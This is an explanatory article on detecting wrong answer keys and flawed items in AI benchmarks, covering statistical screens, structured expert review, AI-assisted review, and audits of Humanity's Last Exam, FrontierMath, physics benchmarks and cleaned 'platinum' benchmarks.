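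Of the 200 highest-ranked items, 95% had wrong keys, compared with 88% for a ranking by item-rest correlation. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key gave 91.5%, so an evaluator can find nearly as many wrong keys from the strong models' failures alone. However, another AI model, GPT-5.4, decided which keys were wrong by weighing several strong models' judgements, so its verdicts may repeat mistakes that strong models share. Land and Bikel also caution that a low d can mean that an item is too hard for even the strongest models, so an evaluator can't use a low d alone to distinguish wrong keys from hard questions.

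Their fit also identified a model that may have learned wrong keys. Skywork-Reward V2, which rates other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the keys they had identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. They suggest that it may have seen the benchmark data in training, or that its developers tuned it too closely to those benchmarks. A model that has learned wrong keys would be scored as correct on those items, which would take them off a list of shared failures. An evaluator who finds such a model should exclude it before deciding which items every model failed.

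### Repeated attempts by a few models

Few evaluators have 60 models at hand, but many can run six models 20 times each. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, did this on six benchmarks with the Qwen3 family, whose models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They ordered the models by accuracy on each benchmark and looked for items where success falls as the models get stronger. The test finds the best-fitting success rates that never fall along this order, and measures how badly they fit:

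D = 2T Σ [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

T is the number of attempts per model, p is a model's observed success rate, and q is its fitted success rate. Hu and colleagues flag an item if a D as large as the item's would arise by chance at most 5% of the time.

One GSM8K question asks how many reports Vince staples from 8 a.m. until 11 p.m. if he staples 30 every 15 minutes. The answer is 1,800, but whoever wrote the key stopped at 11 a.m. and got 360. The six models, from smallest to largest, matched the key in 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 of 20 attempts. The three largest models answered 1,800 in all 60 of their attempts. The best fit in which the success rate never falls as models get larger gives every model the same 23% rate, and D is 81. In 200,000 simulated trials for each of 217 patterns without a real reversal, D never reached 81.

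An evaluator who tested only the three largest models would have found a shared failure with one repeated wrong answer. The smaller models' results add a plausible explanation of the key, since one of these models made the same mistake as the key's writer in 19 of 20 attempts. But if the smaller models had also never matched the key, D would have been zero and the item would have been rated perfectly consistent, however many attempts they made.

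Order violations are also far too common for wrong answer keys to explain most of them. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with an older Qwen family and with a mixed group of models.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| MATH | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Weak models are a more likely cause of these violations than wrong keys on half of GPQA, since the best models score above 90% on its Diamond subset. The two smallest Qwen3 models scored 29% and 30% on GPQA, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A small model that always picks the same option will, by luck, match the key 20 times out of 20 on some items, and these items show a violation whenever larger models fail them. More attempts make that violation look more significant without adding evidence about the key.

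The increase on GSM8K from 4% or 9% to 28% is probably related to mixing models from different developers, which differ in more than overall ability. The flagged items also change with the number of attempts. With five attempts instead of 20, the test result was the same for only 65% of GPQA items, but for 94% of GSM8K and MATH items.

Even a real violation doesn't show what is wrong with the question. One MMLU question about logical fallacies offers both "irrelevant conclusion" and "ignoratio elenchi", the English and Latin names for the same fallacy, but the key accepts only the English one. Two of the six models always chose the Latin name and scored zero, while a smaller model always chose the English name and scored 20 out of 20. The key isn't exactly wrong, but the question rewards a preference for English over Latin.

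### Answer probabilities

A model that answers a multiple-choice question gives each option a probability, and these probabilities contain some information even if the model always picks the same wrong option. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model give the key's answer 20%, 30% and 40%, while another option stays slightly ahead. A somewhat better model may choose the key's answer. If the figures are instead 20%, 8% and 1%, the probability of the key's answer falls as the models improve, as it would if the key were wrong or the question were a trap.

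There is little evidence that this works on text. Guo's ranking of photographs by the average probability of the original label found wrong labels about as often as the strict failure screen did. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* instead measured a model's confidence in its chosen option and how evenly it spreads the remaining probability over the others. The second measure was useless for single items because its values for the same item were almost unrelated across models.

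The researchers therefore replaced the wrong options with names of cities, which should make the keyed answer easy to pick out. Accuracy on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks rose to about 99%. The researchers examined 30 questions that models still got wrong and found that the replacement itself had caused 21 of the failures. On a question about which option is *not* a mammal, for example, every city is a correct answer. The other nine questions had possible faults, including three wrong keys.

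An expert review of 373 of the questions in this test found the nine flawed MMLU questions mentioned earlier. The city test flagged two questions, both among those nine. Adding flags from an AI classifier raised the total to 11, of which four were flawed. Among randomly picked questions, about 2% would be flawed.

The models in the main test were also small open ones, with seven to nine billion parameters. On a saturated benchmark, the probabilities of the leading models matter more, but their developers often don't release them. Sampling a model's answer repeatedly gives a rough substitute, since an option with a 5% probability should come up about once in 20 samples.

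### Sound items that look faulty

Every statistic in this section rests on the assumption that models which do well on the rest of the benchmark should also do well on the item being checked. That assumption can fail even if the question and key are sound. Suppose the table of six models comes from a mathematics benchmark with one stray question about Danish spelling, and only models A and C were trained on much Danish. The marks and the correlation of −0.62 would be the same as for the wrong key.

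Truong and colleagues work out when this happens. If one item needs only mathematics and another only Danish, the correlation between the items has roughly the same sign as the correlation between the two skills across the panel of models. Newer models usually improve at many skills together, so an item that needs a different skill from the others will more often have a low positive correlation with them than a negative one. Negative correlations become likely when the panel contains specialised models that gained one skill and lost another.

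Trap questions are another cause. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time, which takes seven crossings. If a question changes the boat so that it holds all three, the answer key correctly says one crossing. A strong model that has memorised the puzzle may wrongly answer seven, while a weaker model that has never seen it gets the right answer.

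AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark that Truong and colleagues reviewed, contains a less clear-cut case. One prompt uses the Australian slang "bird" for a South Asian woman in business and requests an unflattering story about her. Models that took the word literally and wrote about birds scored higher than models that understood it. The reviewer classed the item as ambiguous, though one could also argue that the grader was right to penalise the stereotype and that the only problem was that some models misunderstood the slang.

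Very hard items also get low correlations simply because so few models solve them. If 60 models have evenly spaced scores and only the strongest solves an item, the item-rest correlation is 0.22, the highest possible in that panel for an item with a single success. That value would still look suspicious next to those of items that half the models solve. A wrong key can also go unflagged if strong models have memorised it, because the item then correlates positively with the rest.

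An evaluator can easily catch some of these false alarms before involving an expert. When a benchmark covers several skills, Hardy and colleagues recommend computing the statistics within each topic. This would compare the Danish question only with other questions about Danish, if there are enough of them. The evaluator can also check whether all the models that match the key come from one developer, which would suggest specialised training or a leaked answer. Neither check helps with the ferry puzzle, where someone has to read the question and notice that the boat is bigger.

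## Having experts and AI reviewers check the failed questions

Only someone who reads the question would notice the bigger boat in the ferry puzzle. So after the evaluator has regraded the responses, compared the models' answers and ranked the items, someone who knows the subject has to work through whatever is left. That person's verdict may depend on whether they saw the question, the key or a model's solution first, so in a careful review they see them one at a time.

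### A review in six steps

1. The reviewer solves the question from exactly the text and images that the models received, without seeing the key or any model's answer, and writes down every assumption they had to make. If a full solution would take days, an outline of the approach has to do.
2. The reviewer checks that the question is well posed. If another specialist could reasonably make a different assumption and get a different answer, the item is flawed.
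3. The reviewer opens the key, along with its worked solution if there is one. If the key differs from their own answer, they look for the first line where the two solutions diverge.
4. The reviewer reads the models' responses, in random order and without the models' names, and checks whether the grader rejected a correct one.
5. The reviewer assigns one cause (flawed item, grader error or model error) or marks the case undecided. They also record whether the models' answer was right, because a wrong key doesn't make the models correct.
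6. A second reviewer repeats the first five steps without seeing the first verdict. If the two disagree, a third reviewer decides, and the evaluator keeps all the verdicts on file.

Checking the key can take much less time than solving the question. In one physics question from Humanity's Last Exam, two observers in relative motion look at the same four stars. The question gives some of the angles between the stars and asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4. The key is −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, and the key must be wrong. The worked solution has the right formula but an arithmetic error in the last line. The correct answer is 2 − √2, which GPT-5.6 Sol gave.

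### Why the reviewer shouldn't see the model's solution first

A model's solution is usually complete, fluent and confident, and following it is easier than deriving one, so a reviewer who reads it first may adopt its assumptions without noticing them. In the sock question from the introduction, the model's 9/38 is right if the first sock stays out of the drawer, and the key's 1/4 is right if it goes back. A reviewer who starts with either answer may not think about the other possibility. Someone who has only the question is more likely to notice that the question leaves this out.

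Reviewers who know that the best models failed every question will also expect to find faults. The evaluator can remove this cue by mixing in questions that models passed, without marking which are which. This also shows how often reviewers find fault with questions the models passed. The medical audit described earlier included 60 such questions and upheld no flags on them, though with a sample that small the true rate could still be as high as 5%.

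Passed questions can be flawed too, and a review of only the failed ones will miss them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports an audit of all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a set on condensed matter theory, that found faults in 30. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all four of its attempts on only 14 questions, so an audit of just those would have missed at least 16 of the 30 flawed questions.

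### The physics audit

A team led from Yale University published the physics audit in September 2026. The team had noticed that physicists were reporting good results with frontier models while the same models scored poorly on physics benchmarks. Faculty members and graduate researchers examined questions from six benchmarks and labeled each case a flawed item (which the paper calls a "benchmark error"), a grader error or a model error. An item with a missing assumption counted as flawed if the answer depended on that assumption and a reader couldn't infer it from the question.

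| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Flawed items | Grader errors | Model errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE-Physics (from Humanity's Last Exam) | The 98 of 202 that GPT-5.6 Sol failed five times | 86 | 4 | 8 | 98 |
| PHYBench (up to olympiad level) | The 56 of 100 that it failed five times | 13 | 40 | 3 | 56 |
| PRISM-Physics (advanced problems) | The 74 of 100 that it failed once | 26 | 48 | 0 | 74 |
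| UGPhysics (undergraduate problems) | The 22 of 100 that it failed once | 18 | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| CritPt (research-level challenges) | 56 of 70, whether or not it failed them | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 26 |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50, whether or not it failed them | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 32 |
| All six | | 194 | 95 | 19 | 308 |

Flawed items make up 63% of the 308 error cases, grader errors 31% and model errors 6%. But the total combines two kinds of count. On the first four benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only answers the grader had rejected. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, they reviewed every question they could, so the total includes flawed items even if the model had solved them. They also couldn't count grader errors there. Of the 250 rejected answers on the first four benchmarks, 143 (57%) involved flawed items, 95 (38%) grader errors and 12 (5%) model errors.

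The mix of causes also depends heavily on the grader. GPT-5.6 Sol had five attempts on both HLE-Physics and PHYBench, but flawed items caused 88% of the rejections on HLE-Physics, while grader errors caused 71% of those on PHYBench. PHYBench uses a program that compares expressions, and it gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same value. An evaluator who has already regraded the responses should expect a mix closer to that of HLE-Physics, where flawed items caused 86 of the 94 failures that remained after excluding four grader errors.

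The number of model errors is a minimum because reviewers labelled an item flawed whenever the question or key was defective, even if the model's response was also wrong.

### How far the reviewers agreed

Two physics PhD students labelled 196 of the 250 rejected answers, and one labelled each of the other 54. The pairs disagreed on 56 of the 196 (29%), and a third review settled those cases. Their 71% agreement is clearly better than the 47% or so expected if reviewers had assigned labels at random in the final proportions, but it is not impressive.

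In 34 of the 56 disputes, one reviewer saw a flawed item and the other a grader error. These disputes matter little for judging the model, because under either verdict the failure isn't evidence of a limit in the model. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't. If all 22 had been ruled model errors, the audit would have found at most 34 among the 250 rejections, or 14%. The finding that most rejections weren't the model's fault therefore holds however these disputes are settled, but the exact number of real failures is uncertain. On HLE-Physics, reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault on 13 questions, more than the 8 that were finally counted as model errors.

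The agreement may also be inflated because the students saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, along with the question, the key and the model's response. If that review was mistaken, it could have misled both students in the same way. The audit had no comparison group working without the review, so nobody knows how much it affected the verdicts.

On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the reviewers outlined their own approach before reading any reference solution, which is closer to the procedure above. But each question had only one reviewer, who could use AI tools. On CritPt, the reviewer's solution also served as the answer key, so a reviewer who relied too much on a model could have graded GPT-5.6 Sol against an answer much like its own. The rules required reviewers to verify their results independently, though a second solver would have been a better safeguard.

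Anthropic's separate review of CritPt also found many faulty problem statements, which gives some support to the Yale team's findings. According to the physics auditors, Anthropic had experts correct 31 problem statements and then measured 88.4% for its own Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on the Yale team's corrected version. The scores are this close partly by luck, since the question sets, models and graders all differ.

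### A repaired question

Challenge 44 in CritPt is about the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which quantum spins sit on the corners of a honeycomb lattice and each interacts with its three neighbours. In this question, the lattice is small, its edges wrap around, and all the interactions have strength J = 1. The task is to find the number of lowest-energy states, how many of them belong to a class called flux-free, and their energy to three decimal places.

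Anyone solving it has to begin with the Hamiltonian, the expression for the system's energy, which the question never gives. Physicists write the interactions either with Pauli matrices (σ) or with spin operators (S), where S = σ/2. Each interaction multiplies two of these together:

S × S = (σ/2) × (σ/2) = (σ × σ)/4

With J = 1 in both cases, one convention therefore gives four times the energy of the other. The number of lowest-energy states doesn't change, but the last part of the question has two defensible answers. The reviewer can tell without seeing the key that the item fails the second step of the review.

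The expert repaired the question by adding the missing expression:

H = −Σ σˣσˣ − Σ σʸσʸ − Σ σᶻσᶻ

Each sum runs over the pairs of neighbours joined by one of the three kinds of bond. The repair corrects the size and sign of the energy and changes nothing else in the question.

The expert judged that both conventions are common in the field, but another expert might disagree. If one convention is usual and a specialist ought to know it, then the error would be the model's for choosing the other.

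A missing convention doesn't always stop a model from reaching the right answer either. Given the original wording of the 56 CritPt challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol reached the reviewers' answer at least once on 49. Only 35 of the 56 were free of faults, so it must have reached the reviewers' answer on at least 14 of the 21 flawed ones. A flaw in a question may therefore explain a failure, but someone has to read the responses to find out whether it does.

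### Scores before and after the audit

The physics auditors repaired most of the flawed questions on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark but removed those on the other four benchmarks, so the scores before and after cover different questions. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116. The number of right answers per attempt fell from about 95 to 91, so the whole increase in the average comes from dropping 86 questions. On PRISM-Physics, the average rose from 13.0% of 100 questions to 94.6% of 74, or from 13 right answers to 70. Most of this increase comes from better grading.

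Removing flawed questions only from the failures also biases the score upwards, because flawed questions that the model happened to pass stay in the set and count as successes. On HLE-Physics, nobody reviewed the 104 questions that the model had passed.

In 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. It found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Because OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, this rate doesn't apply to the rest of the set.

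### Three reviews of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Its contributors list more than 400 affiliations, so no small team could check all the answers from its own knowledge.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published the first large outside audit, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. The company used one of its own agents and outside experts to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions that don't need an image. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

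An answer that a paper contradicts isn't necessarily wrong, because the paper may be mistaken or may describe different conditions. But anyone can look up the paper, which makes this method easier to check than a model's opinion. Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, later ran its own checks and reported an error rate of 18%. Even the lower figure is far too high for a test on which a few points separate the leading models.

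One explanation is that the builders accepted only questions that the leading models failed. Under that rule, a wrong key let in questions the models could solve, because the models' correct answers were marked as failures. Contributors had little reason to suspect a mistake, because they were trying to stump the models.

If such a filter keeps one question in ten, including every question with a wrong key, the share with wrong keys rises from 3% of submissions to 30% of accepted questions. Human reviewers could still have caught the wrong keys, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

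The filter is probably not the only cause. PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics take their questions from existing exercises and exams, yet the Yale team's random samples had at least 26 and 18 flawed items per 100, respectively, compared with at least 43 for HLE-Physics. Evidently, the existing questions also contain many faults, or benchmark builders introduce faults when they adapt them.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside experts judged whether the question, the answer and the worked solution were valid. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the team used their answers to spot strong disagreement with the key. Internal experts then made the final decision. In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs for the faulty items, and the internal experts chose between the proposals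 or combined them.

The result was 668 items accepted as they stood (27%), 1,143 repaired (46%) and 689 left uncertain (28%). These figures don't mean that almost three-quarters of the benchmark is broken, because a repair may have changed only the worked solution, which plays no part in grading. The published scores give a better estimate of the damage. If only the items with a changed question or key gain anything, then

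gain on the whole set = share of items changed × gain on those items

GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole set and 38.04 points on the changed items, and the ratio of these gains puts the share of changed items at 26%. Four of the other six models with published results also give 26%, and the last two give 24% and 29%. So Zhai and colleagues apparently changed the question or key of about a quarter of the text-only items, and the uncertain items may contain more faults.

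The seven models scored between 8% and 20% on the changed items before the corrections and between 43% and 52% afterwards. The old keys had clearly lowered the scores, but the models still got about half of these items wrong. An evaluator who assumed that the models had solved every question with a bad key would have greatly overestimated them. Reviewers should therefore record whether the models' answer is right as well as whether the key is wrong.

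The higher scores don't prove that the new keys are correct. Models helped flag suspicious items and proposed some of the repairs, so reviewers may have changed some keys to match a mistake the models share, which would also raise scores. But the reviewers can't simply have copied the models' answers, since half of the responses still fail. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but the Qwen model in the table gained about as much as its competitors.

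Some corrections are also debatable. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes text and a larger target model accepts or rejects it. One question is what acceptance rate to expect if the same model is used for both roles. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right for the algorithm in theory, but an engineer who took the question to be about real hardware could defend the original answer.

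The results also depend on the reviewers' expertise. Among the physics items that failed the first stage, Zhai and colleagues confirmed fewer than 30% of the answers and left most of the others uncertain. The Yale team, which had specialists in many branches of physics, judged 86 of the 98 questions it reviewed to be flawed. It is reasonable for reviewers outside their field to mark an answer "uncertain", but that doesn't establish whether the models were wrong.

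### An AI-assisted review of FrontierMath

It's hard to find enough specialists to check a benchmark like FrontierMath, which consists of original mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Even at six hours each, solving all 350 again without seeing the answers would take 2,100 hours.

Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, therefore used AI systems for the first pass. In a notice of May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. A full human review followed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the outcome, released on 12 June:

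| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 (undergraduate to advanced graduate level) | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (research level) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final figure, 42%, is higher than the third that the AI review flagged. Either the human reviewers found further errors, or they also corrected minor ones that the AI review hadn't counted as fatal. Neither notice explains how the AI systems produced their flags or how many flags the human reviewers rejected, so the figures don't give an error rate for the AI review.

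Epoch also didn't state in the notices whether errors were more common among problems that no model had solved. The table provides only indirect evidence. If errors were concentrated in the hardest problems, Tier 4 should have a higher error rate, but its rate is slightly lower. However, Epoch removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and less than 2% of the others, so the errors it found in Tier 4 were more often impossible to fix. Neither comparison settles the question, because each tier includes both solved and unsolved problems. Epoch could settle it by publishing how many of the 147 affected problems had a correct response on record before the review.

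*FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a Substack commentary by abvx, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped find many of the errors, and that many were lost signs and off-by-one answers. Epoch's notices don't confirm this. If it's true, the correction could favour GPT-5.5 a little, because a model is most likely to flag keys that differ from its own answers and miss wrong keys that match them. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. But any such advantage was too small to put OpenAI ahead. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark when it came out.

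### How reliable AI reviewers are

Guo measured how well AI reviewers find wrong labels on photographs whose correct labels people have established. The reviewers were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and a label counted as flagged only if both marked it wrong. Recall is the share of wrong labels that they flagged, and precision is the share of flagged labels that were wrong.

| Photographs | Share with a wrong label | Recall | Precision |
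| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs that pass ImageNet-Hard's failure screen | 49% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs that eight classifiers all fail | 51% | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from other collections | 41% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Random ImageNet photographs | 11% | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | 32% | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 0.07 | not given |

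The same two judges found almost three-quarters of the wrong labels in one group but only 1 of 14 in ImageNet-A. Guo doesn't explain why they found so few there. ImageNet-A's builders selected clear photographs by hand, which presumably removed the obvious mistakes and left subtle ones.

Measuring recall on one set of images and using it to correct the count on another didn't work either. The judges flagged 4% of a sample from ImageNet-A. Correcting that figure with their error rates on four groups of ImageNet images gave an estimate of 0% to 3%, well below the human annotator's 10%. Anyone who relies on AI reviewers therefore has to test them on items of the same kind and compare their verdicts with people's. People miss errors too. In a test with known answers, Guo's annotator overlooked 4 of 14 wrong labels but didn't flag any correct ones.

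The figures also imply that the judges wrongly flagged about 12% of the correct labels on photographs selected because classifiers failed them, compared with about 3% on random photographs. Precision was still higher on the failed photographs, but only because wrong labels are so common there. A search for real limits needs to keep the difficult photographs with correct labels, and the judges were more likely to reject those.

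These results are for photographs, and the rates for written questions could differ a lot. An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the tested models. Suppose a list has 100 shared failures, 60 with wrong keys and 40 that the models really got wrong. An AI reviewer flags 54 of the wrong keys, but it also repeats the models' mistakes on 20 of the other 40 questions and flags their correct keys. Of its 74 flags, 27% are false. If the evaluator then replaces every flagged key with the reviewer's answer, the models get credit for 20 mistakes, and half of the real failures disappear from the list.

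A second AI reviewer may repeat the first one's mistakes, so adding one removes fewer of these false flags than expected. It helps more if it relies on a different kind of evidence, such as a calculation, a literature search like the one FutureHouse's agent ran, or a counterexample that a person can check. For example, 1 − cos θ is never negative, which disproves the answer key to the star question regardless of which model points it out.

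## Showing that a shared failure is a real limit of current models

A reviewer may clear a flawed item. Suppose 60 of 100 shared failures are flawed items, and a reviewer catches 70% of the flawed items and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The reviewer clears 36 sound items and 18 flawed ones, so a third of the cleared items are flawed. A 70% catch rate is realistic, since Guo's human annotator did about as well.

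Anyone who claims that an item is beyond current models therefore needs positive evidence. There are five main kinds:

- Experts who have not seen the key arrive at the same answer.
- Someone can point to the mistake in the models' reasoning.
- The models also fail new questions of the same kind.
- A hint or a sub-question shows which step they can't do.
- A later model solves the item, and its answer matches the key.

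Independent solutions, whether from experts or a later model, support the answer key. The other evidence helps explain why the models fail. A good case needs both kinds of evidence, because even when the key is correct, every model can fail for a mundane reason such as a length limit.

### Experts who reach the key on their own

If two specialists solve a question separately and both get the seven-digit number in the key, the key is probably right, though both could be making an assumption that the question doesn't state. Their agreement is weaker evidence on a four-option question, where two people guessing at random would both match the key 6% of the time.

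Experts also make mistakes when correcting answer keys. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, compared their corrections of 100 high-school maths questions with those from an earlier expert review. The two reviews agreed on 99 questions. On the remaining one, an expert had replaced a correct key with a wrong one.

Guo used the two relabellings of ImageNet to find photographs that are difficult but correctly labelled. Of the 5,735 photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, 444 show the labelled object and nothing else from ImageNet's classes, according to both relabellings. Guo then tested 36 models that had not been used to select the photographs.

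| Photographs | Number | Average accuracy of the 36 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole validation set | 50,000 | 79% |
| Missed by at least 50 of the 66 classifiers | 5,735 | 22% |
| The confirmed ones among these 5,735 | 444 | 44% |
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | 1,892 | 7% |
| The confirmed ones among these 1,892 | 41 | 25% |

Accuracy doubles on the 444 confirmed photographs but stays far below 79%, so some of these photographs are really hard for the models. Guo got much the same result on ImageNet-V2, where the models scored 23% on the screened photographs, 45% on the 265 confirmed ones and 72% on the whole set.

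Wrong labels explain only part of the rise from 22% to 44%. Guo's figures imply that the models score about 30% on the screened photographs with correct labels. The rest of the rise comes from requiring a single object and two confirmations, which probably also removes photographs that people find hard to make out. The 444 photographs that passed the check are therefore probably easier than the correctly labelled ones that didn't.

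The results for the 41 photographs show how much an apparent limit depends on which models are tested. All 66 classifiers missed every photograph, but the best of the other 36 models got 20 right.

### Simple questions that models still got wrong

When scores on a benchmark stall at 95%, people often assume that the last 5% is noise. In February 2025, Vendrow and colleagues tested this assumption on fifteen older benchmarks, ranging from one-step arithmetic to reading comprehension. They gave the questions, or a random sample of them, to several leading models and read every question that at least one model had missed. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions. They called the revised sets platinum benchmarks, meaning that a perfect score should be possible.

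The table shows six of the fifteen, with the average number of errors per model before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Errors before | Errors after | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (primary-school maths) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
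| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU high-school maths | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

Flawed questions and answer keys caused more than half of the errors on 8 of the 14 benchmarks with such a comparison. But real errors remained on nearly all of them. The most reliable of the 24 models and settings, OpenAI's o1 with high reasoning effort, still missed 23 of the 3,000 cleaned questions.

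One GSM8K question shows why it helps to identify the mistake. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't show up. She invites 16 friends and bags cost $2 each, so she needs 12 bags, which cost $24. Ten of the 24 models answered $18, apparently because they reduced the 16 guests to 12 and then multiplied by 0.75 again. A reviewer who saw only the answer counts might have suspected that the key was wrong.

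Some errors on the cleaned sets are less clear. A SQuAD2.0 passage says that builders mark existing utility lines before they dig a foundation, which makes damage to the lines less likely. The question is what *digging* a foundation prevents damage to. The key treats this as unanswerable, since the marking prevents the damage, but 20 of the 24 models answered "utility lines" or something similar. Vendrow and colleagues count this as a model failure, though the models arguably gave a sensible answer to a clumsy question. Nobody reread the questions that all the models passed, so some flawed ones may also remain in the cleaned sets.

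Vendrow and colleagues then checked whether a failure would recur on new questions. One question about a historical passage was "What happened second: Russians blocked Azov or Treaty of Constantinople?" Several models correctly wrote that the blockade came first, but then gave it as their answer. The researchers had GPT-4o write 50 new historical passages and pick two events from each. They made two questions from each pair, swapping the order of the events, for a total of 100.

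Three models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small) got more than 85% of the new questions wrong, when guessing would get only 50% wrong. A score that far below chance suggests the models could tell which event came first but wrongly gave it as the answer. A wrong key to the original question can't explain this, and swapping the events rules out a preference for the first one mentioned. Many other models failed at least a quarter of the new questions, while the median error rate on the original question's benchmark was below 3%.

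Variants can mislead if they copy a fault from the original. If the sock question from the introduction were turned into a hundred questions about gloves and marbles, all of them would omit whether the first object is put back, and models would "fail" them all in the same way. A copied fault is unlikely to explain the failures in the history test, because some models had no trouble with the wording. GPT-4o may have made mistakes in some passages, but it is very unlikely to have made them in 85% of them.

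This kind of evidence also goes out of date quickly. The 24 models and settings in Vendrow and colleagues' test were current in January 2025, so we can't use their error counts to judge the models of 2026. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes leading models that apply simple eligibility rules correctly but fail when the rules contain chains of exceptions. Only six weeks later, several of its results did not replicate with the same prompt and test software.

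### The 45 physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol kept missing

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* also looks at the failures that remained after its auditors corrected or removed flawed questions. On 45 of the 462 remaining questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. The last column of the table is calculated from the share of questions the model solved at least once.

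| Benchmark | Questions after correction | Fewer than two accepted answers | No accepted answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE-Physics | 116 | 19 | 10 |
| PHYBench | 87 | 6 | 4 |
| UGPhysics | 82 | 6 | 5 |
| CritPt | 54 | 6 | 3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 49 | 5 | 1 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 462 | 45 | 26 |

The model therefore solved 19 of the 45 questions once, which suggests it is more unreliable than unable on those. Other models may solve some of the remaining 26, since these are the failures of a single model. A few of the keys may also be wrong. The original audit of HLE-Physics covered only 12 of the 116 questions that stayed in, so at least 7 of the 19 listed here were not part of it. The auditors later reviewed all 45 for patterns and describe three.

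The first pattern is answering a related question. An HLE-Physics problem asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of certain vacuum diagrams. Such diagrams stand for terms in a calculation, and a symmetry factor counts the ways to rearrange a diagram without changing it. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192. But it then added their reciprocals:

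1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128 = 35/384, or about 0.09

Physicists divide each term by its symmetry factor, so they usually need the reciprocals, but this question asked for the factors themselves.

In other cases the model overlooked a possibility that the question allowed. One CMT-Benchmark question is about electrons that can hop with strength t between the sites of a lattice. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the claim that the system is a superconductor. The question explicitly allows t = 0, where the electrons can't move from one site to another. They can still form pairs, but pairing alone doesn't make a superconductor, so the claim is false. The auditors were right to blame the model because the question includes this special case, even if a specialist might find it uninteresting.

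GPT-5.6 Sol also used correct results where they don't apply. In one HLE-Physics question, a projectile explodes in flight. Its centre of mass stays on the original path as long as gravity is the only outside force. The model applied this rule to the fragments' landing points, which is valid only if the fragments all land at the same moment.

An invented example without air resistance shows why. A shell that would have landed 200 metres away bursts into two equal pieces at the top of its path, 100 metres out. The explosion pushes one piece straight down and the other straight up, so both keep their horizontal speed. The first lands after half the normal falling time, at 150 metres, and the second after twice the normal time, at 300 metres. The average is 225 metres, not 200, because the rule stopped applying once the first piece hit the ground.

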